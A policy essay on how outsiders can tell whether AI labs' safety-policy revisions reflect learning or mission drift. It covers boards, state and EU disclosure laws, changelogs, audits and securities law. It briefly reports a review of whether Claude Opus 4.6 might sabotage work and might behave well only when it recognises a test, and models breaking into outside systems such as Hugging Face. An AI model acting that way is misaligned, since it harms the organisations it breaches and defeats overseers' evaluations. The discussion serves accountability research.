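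Even the trustees' majority on the board can be fragile. In early October, before the prospectus, the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed seven seats, four of them for directors chosen by the Trust, and one of those four was vacant. If the Trust's three remaining directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote.

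Public documents also don't make clear exactly how others could override the Trust. loops found no provision in the company's charter at the time that let shareholders do so, but noted that the trust agreement is secret and presumably contains one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trustees if they act together. Most of these people have a large financial stake. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns roughly 1.4 per cent of the company, or about $14 billion if Anthropic is worth $1 trillion. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of this, which would still leave nearly $3 billion.

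The trustees' expertise is another limit. The lawyers who designed the Trust described it as a group of experts in AI and ethics (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They could probably recognise a weak excuse, but they would need advisers who don't work for Anthropic to judge a technical claim about safeguards.

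OpenAI's non-profit has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trustees. When the company restructured in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model, which the trustees can't do directly. State attorneys general negotiated the terms, so OpenAI would find them harder to drop than a policy on its website.

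But the foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares, then worth around $130 billion, so stopping a profitable model could cost it money that it would otherwise spend on charity. At first, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling themselves. Neither company has a body that is free of financial interest, expert enough to judge the evidence and able to refuse a change to its safety policy.

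### A model clause for a promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's 2023 pledge as a commitment to pause "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. A lab that wanted to make such a pledge today and still leave room to learn could write something like the clause below. The reviewers in the clause are a panel that has its own technical advisers and no financial interest in the lab.

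| Text of the clause | The excuse it rules out |
|---|---|
| If we cannot show that a model is below the danger threshold, we will stop training more capable models until the listed safeguards are in place. | "The tests were inconclusive." |
| We may make an exception if a competitor has released a comparable model without these safeguards, or if two independent studies find that a missing safeguard would not reduce the risk. Any other reason needs the agreement of every reviewer. | "Circumstances had changed." |
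| A majority of the reviewers must approve each exception. If they do not answer, we have no permission. | "We looked at it carefully and were satisfied." |
| If the meaning of a term is in doubt, the reviewers decide. Until then, we follow the stricter reading. | "The wording was ambiguous." |
| Before training resumes, we will tell all staff, the board and the government, in the same words, that we cannot show it is safe and why we are going ahead. | "We never hid it. It was in a footnote." |
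| We will wait 30 days after approval, unless the reviewers find that waiting would itself cause serious harm. | "There was no time to ask anyone." |
| An exception covers one model and ends after 90 days. | "We settled this last year." |
| We will give away any profit from a model trained under an exception. | "Money had nothing to do with it." |
| To loosen any part of this clause, including this sentence, we need the reviewers' approval and must publish the new text 90 days in advance. | "It was always a living document." |

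The clause answers some of Karnofsky's objections. The lab does not have to claim that a catastrophe is imminent, it can respond to careless rivals, and it can correct a badly designed rule. It would still have to pause while its tests were inconclusive and its rivals were behaving well, and Karnofsky might reject the clause for that reason alone. The row about profit would probably be the hardest for a listed company's shareholders to accept.

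Under this clause, Anthropic could not have used its rivals as grounds for an exception in February 2026, because by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It could still have proposed version 3.0 as a permanent change by publishing the text on 26 November 2025. The rewrite took about a year, so three months' notice would have been a tolerable delay. Williams and Freund could then have suggested their extra commitments before the reviewers decided whether to approve the new policy. But the reviewers might also have rejected the new policy, leaving Anthropic with a rule that Karnofsky thought was distorting its judgment of risk.

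## Disclosures and outside checks that make a change testable

A panel that can refuse a change still needs evidence to judge it by. If a lab shows its reviewers only the new text and a well-argued reason, they know little more than the public could learn from the lab's blog. Each test of a lab's motives requires its own kind of record and someone able to check it.

| Question about a revision | Record that would help answer it | Who could check it |
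|---|---|---|
| What did it change? | Both versions, and a list of every material change | Anyone |
| Did the lab's beliefs follow the evidence? | Dated forecasts, and a list of every study the lab started | Anyone, once the lab publishes them |
| Would the opposite finding have tightened the rule? | A note, written before the study, of what each result would do to the policy | Reviewers who saw the note at the time |
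| Did the reason come before the opportunity? | The first document that gives the reason, and the date when the lab set its launch schedule | An auditor with access to internal files |
| Does the lab follow the reason when it is expensive? | Delays and refused contracts, with cost estimates from the time | An auditor, because the contracts are confidential |

The law now gives the public part of the first record and very little of the others.

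### What the law requires when a lab rewrites its policy

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define the term. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses almost the same words (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

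Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Zhu reports that signatories must send each update of their framework to the EU's AI Office, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must provide | New text and a justification | New text and a justification | New text and a changelog |
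| Who receives it | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. New York first planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, but lawmakers cut them to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A lab that stands to gain $100 million by skipping outside tests would probably worry more about the publicity than about a $1 million fine.

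A company can also avoid the fine by loosening the rule before it breaks it. Because it has 30 days to explain the change, it can launch a model first and explain the new rule afterwards. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, it explained the change straight away. Under a law like California's, it could have waited until 13 June, 22 days after it launched Claude Opus 4.

The duty also covers only the document that a company writes to satisfy the law. For Anthropic that is its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the company probably had no legal obligation to justify dropping the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, though it voluntarily gave a very long justification. In the compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog as well as a justification, which is more than California requires.

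Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In New York, a company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. A lab that invented a reason for a revision could therefore be liable, but a lab that chose the most respectable of several true reasons probably would not be. The second lab is also harder to detect, because readers can't tell from its published justification what other reasons it had.

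Regulators will see somewhat more than the public. California requires a company to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. A regulator could use them to find that a company had loosened its public policy while its view of a danger stayed the same, but only by comparing the summaries with the policy.

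Both states' laws also require a company that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redaction, and to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later read the redacted text. A company's framework must also describe any criteria that trigger an update. If a lab wrote those criteria precisely, outsiders could check whether a later revision met them. But nothing stops a lab from writing that it will update the framework "when appropriate".

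### Why a justification can leave out the change

Suppose the invented lab that deletes its promise of four weeks of outside testing also halves, in the same revision, the number of staff who must approve a release. Within 30 days it publishes the new text with this explanation: "Experience has shown that several of our procedures duplicated one another, so we have simplified them." The explanation may be true, and it is a justification, but it doesn't tell readers that the lab has dropped one promise and weakened the other.

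The EU's changelog is only a little better. A company has to state how the framework changed, but it can meet that requirement by writing "we made our testing requirements more flexible." Lawmakers asked for reasons, but companies can give reasons for a group of changes without naming any of them. Zhu found that companies did this for about a third of material changes.

Zhu therefore proposes a duty to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that a reader can check against the text. The invented lab would have to write something like this:

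- **Removed (weaker).** Outside testers no longer get four weeks with each new model before release.
- **Changed (weaker).** Three people must approve a release, down from six.

The lab could still give its explanation underneath. Readers would then know what the lab was explaining, and could ask whether approval by six people had really duplicated anything.

A list also matters to auditors, who compare what a company does with what it has promised to do. If they work only from the current text, their baseline includes every earlier change the company made silently. An auditor who arrived at the invented lab in July would find that it had followed all its rules, because in May the lab had deleted a rule it found inconvenient.

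New York may not need another law to require such lists. The office that will run the RAISE Act, in the state's Department of Financial Services, can make its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act lets the office consider further publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. In Europe, the AI Office already receives each version from the companies that signed the Code, so it could compile the lists itself.

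Under a listing duty, a company would decide for itself which changes were material, and could treat an awkward one as a matter of style. Also requiring a redline would help, since a reader could look for marked edits that were missing from the list. A redline alone is not enough, because it marks a tightened safeguard and a corrected comma the same way. Zhu found that Anthropic's redline of version 3.1 did not make clear the direction of two of the five material changes.

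Sometimes the direction of a change is debatable. If a lab replaces a fixed limit with case-by-case judgment, it may become stricter with some models and laxer with others. Zhu counts any mixed change as a weakening, which keeps the statistics consistent but would be unfair as a legal rule. A company should be able to label a change "mixed" and describe both effects.

Long lists of changes could also make a lab look worse for simplifying its promises in good faith. If it merges five overlapping promises into one, the press might report that it deleted four safeguards. The lab could reduce this problem by grouping the changes that came from one decision, while still listing each one. Grouping would also help critics avoid counting one decision as five pieces of evidence.

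More troubling, labs might write vaguer policies. A company with 70 precise commitments may have to list dozens of changes, while one that promised only "appropriate testing" would never have to list a change to its tests, so the duty would fall hardest on the labs that had told the public most. Lawmakers could counter this with well-written minimum requirements for a framework, such as named thresholds and a named consequence for crossing each one. I still think the list would be worth having, because a policy that is vague from the start misleads fewer people than a precise one that changes without notice.

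The list would show what changed, which people currently have to work out by comparing long documents. It would reveal almost nothing about the motive, since a lab can describe a change accurately and still be insincere about the reason.

### How similar duties have worked elsewhere

Medical researchers have for years had a duty to declare changes to their plans. Before a clinical trial starts, they register the outcomes they plan to measure, so that they can't wait for the results and then report whichever look best. If they switch outcomes later, they should disclose and explain the switch under the CONSORT reporting guidelines.

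Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked how well this worked for the COMPare project. Over six weeks beginning in October 2015, they compared every trial published in five leading medical journals with its registered plan. All five journals had endorsed the guidelines, but only nine of the 67 trials had reported their outcomes correctly. Together, the papers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without declaring them. The team sent the journals correction letters about the other 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, typically after about three months, and some editors defended the papers.

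Publicly endorsing a duty to declare changes is clearly not enough to make researchers and editors follow it. The journals could have checked the registered plans but mostly did not. But because the plans were registered, the project's small team, which had no official powers, could identify the undeclared changes in every trial without having to prove that anybody had acted in bad faith. Some of the researchers had probably just misunderstood the rules.

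Outsiders could do this because the researchers did not control the registry. AI companies mostly publish their policies on their own websites, where they can replace or withdraw them, as Anthropic did with three versions of its compliance framework. A public archive run by a regulator would be cheap and would keep the earlier text available to anyone checking a list against it. It would not show why a company changed its policy, just as a trial registry does not show why a researcher switched outcomes.

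Company law offers a closer comparison with the duty to give reasons. Under the "comply or explain" codes common in Europe, a listed company must either follow each provision on matters such as independent directors or explain why it has not. A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics, found that companies gave no adequate explanation in over 60 per cent of the cases where they departed from a recommendation. Some gave only a general reason, and others gave none.

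British companies did little better. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 of them between 1998 and 2004. More companies followed the code over time, but those that didn't often gave stock explanations. In another British study, Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li found signs that investors were more willing to tolerate departures from the code when a company's shares were doing well. If investors in AI labs behave the same way, a successful lab can give a poor reason for loosening a rule and face little pushback from them.

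The codes have one advantage over the AI laws. Outside bodies write them and number the provisions, so a reader at least knows which rule a company has departed from. An AI company writes its own rules and may justify a change without identifying it. But the corporate evidence gives no reason to expect that a list of changes would produce candid explanations. A lab would probably list its changes properly and give the same bland reason for most of them.

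These figures can't be compared with Zhu's rates, because trial outcomes, governance provisions and safety commitments are different things to count. But they show that the problem is not limited to AI companies, which is a reason to be a little slower to treat an incomplete changelog as a sign of a corrupted mission.

### Who decides what a safety rule means

Even a perfect changelog would not have settled the argument over whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against GPT-5.3-Codex pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the safeguards for the model's "High" cybersecurity rating. Much later in the report, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

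The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors the labs' promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that former OpenAI employee Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

OpenAI's reading, which limited the safeguards to models that can also work alone for long periods, has some logic. A model that loses track of its task after an hour is less able to carry out a long scheme than one that can work for a week. But under this reading, the safeguards would become compulsory only when OpenAI detected that kind of autonomy, and it had no robust test for it.

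No independent body could rule on the dispute before the model went on sale. California's attorney general can seek a penalty afterwards, and a court would have to interpret the framework. New York's act rules out private lawsuits over violations, so enforcement there would also depend on the attorney general's willingness to sue, for at most $1 million or $3 million.

Even a clear ruling on what the words required would not show whether OpenAI's staff had sincerely read them more narrowly. To judge that, one would want to see how they had interpreted the clause before anything depended on it. An internal guide from 2025 that applied the safeguards only to autonomous models would make OpenAI's defence look honest. The defence would look like an excuse if the narrow reading first appeared after the company had rated the model "High" and set a launch date.

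In many countries a company can describe a planned transaction to the tax authority and ask for a binding ruling on how it will be taxed. When an AI lab publishes a safeguard rule, it could likewise ask an independent panel what any unclear parts mean, before it knows which reading will be burdensome. The panel would publish its answers, and every later dispute would start from them. Critics could also submit questions, since labs would not think of every one in advance.

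Gallagher would go further and stop companies from writing the rules themselves. American accounting standards come from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit overseen by a federal regulator, and few people think a listed company should write the rules for its own audit. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set the results it wanted and license private bodies to compete to develop ways of achieving them. Labs might choose the most lenient body, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw a body's licence.

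Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to decide on the best standards, and that the flexibility of California's law may be a strength. Gallagher agrees that officials probably shouldn't write the technical rules. Ball's objection applies much less to a panel that only interprets, because it would need no new standards. It could start with the promises companies have already published.

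### Outside reviewers of the evidence

Anthropic's policy seldom makes outside review of its Risk Reports compulsory, but the company has sought some reviews without being required to.

METR, the non-profit that drafted the 2023 escape clause, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. In March 2026 METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was less satisfied with the method. It warned in particular that the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring.

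Criticism of this kind is more useful than a plain endorsement. It identifies an assumption that several findings share, so readers can see how much of the case depends on it. It also provides a way to test whether Anthropic learns. The company listed the same limitation in its August report, and anyone can check whether its later reports measure the problem better or only repeat the caveat.

A reviewer of a finished report can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But she usually can't tell which studies the lab decided not to run, or whether it redefined a threshold because the old definition had stopped making sense or because a model was about to cross it. To find out, her assignment would have to include reviewing the first document that proposed the change, the launch schedule at the time, and a list of every relevant study the lab had started.

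She could publish her findings without revealing anything confidential. A statement such as "We have seen a memo giving this reason, written five months before the company set the launch date" would give readers the most important fact about timing. The memo could still be insincere, but people are much less likely to write an excuse before they need one.

A lab could prove part of this without an auditor by publishing a cryptographic hash of each important memo on the day it is written. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one word of the file changes the string. When the lab releases the memo, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. But a lab could hash one memo predicting that its rivals will slow down and another predicting that they won't, then release whichever turned out to be convenient. Outsiders should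 therefore insist that the lab eventually release every memo it has hashed, or show them all to an auditor.

### The White House accord

The newest outside check is a one-page accord on AI safety that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as "deliberately light-touch". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the companies' boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

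The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

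According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is a sensible check after a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. A good auditor might find unauthorised behaviour that a company had missed or played down.

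An audit of whether a system works as its designers intended reveals almost nothing about mission drift. If a company decides to remove a safeguard and its model then runs without it, the system is working as intended, and the auditor could give it a clean report. To detect a change in the company's intentions, the auditor would have to compare its present conduct with its earlier promises.

An earlier version of California's SB 53, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and sent a summary to the attorney general within 30 days. The enacted law has no such requirement. An audit like this would have covered the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it would have checked OpenAI against its rules as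 they stood, even if OpenAI had loosened them beforehand.

The December deadline will still provide some evidence, because six companies have to do the same thing at the same time. Merely meeting it will show little, since hiring an auditor is cheap. The terms of the auditors' contracts would show more. A company takes a real risk of embarrassment if it lets its auditor read internal messages, ask whether the company has kept its published promises and publish findings without permission. But it could also meet the deadline by hiring a friendly consultancy to check a few product features. Outsiders will be able to tell which it did only if the companies publish the terms.

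### Leaks, lawsuits and the share prospectus

The clearest evidence about motives has usually come from messages that a company did not intend to publish. Elon Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's early emails about openness public. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported on internal emails about OpenAI's security. According to Duball's summary of the report, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face, and executives had called for faster testing. A justification filed under SB 53 would not have included this information.

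The California Legislature's *SB 53* bars a company from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks, and the act does not protect them for telling a journalist. The company must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and an employee who sues successfully over a breach can recover legal fees. New York's act has no equivalent section.

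These rules work better for an employee who has found a hidden danger than for one who has watched a company change. Suppose a policy manager knows that executives chose a launch date and then asked her to find reasons for dropping a safeguard. If the reasons are true and the company has published them, it may not have broken any law. Unless she can also point to a specific danger, she risks her career by revealing that the launch date came before the reasons, which is the one fact that would show the company had drifted rather than learned.

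A company that sells shares to the public takes on a stricter duty. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue the company if its prospectus contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission, and they do not have to prove that it meant to deceive them. In the 2015 Omnicare case, the Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion can also mislead if the company does not hold that opinion or leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion.

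Suppose a lab writes in its prospectus that it believes its safeguards are adequate, while its own forecasts put their chance of failing at 30 per cent. Investors could demand those forecasts in court, along with the emails about them. This is one of the few ways an outsider could compare what a lab's leaders told the public with what they believed at the time.

Securities law is of limited use here, however. A company can protect itself by warning of almost everything, and Anthropic's prospectus warns of catastrophe and of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Most securities suits end in dismissal or a settlement, often before much evidence becomes public. Investors can also recover only their losses, so if a lab abandons a promise to pause and its shares rise, shareholders have nothing to sue for, even if the company lied about its reasons. Securities law therefore works best against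 drift that hurts the business, but the labs' critics are mainly worried about profitable drift.

People harmed by a model have a different interest. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California law against unauthorised access to computers. If the case reaches an exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs could learn what OpenAI's managers knew about the danger and how they decided to respond. They would be much less likely to learn why the company rewrote a policy unrelated to the break-in.
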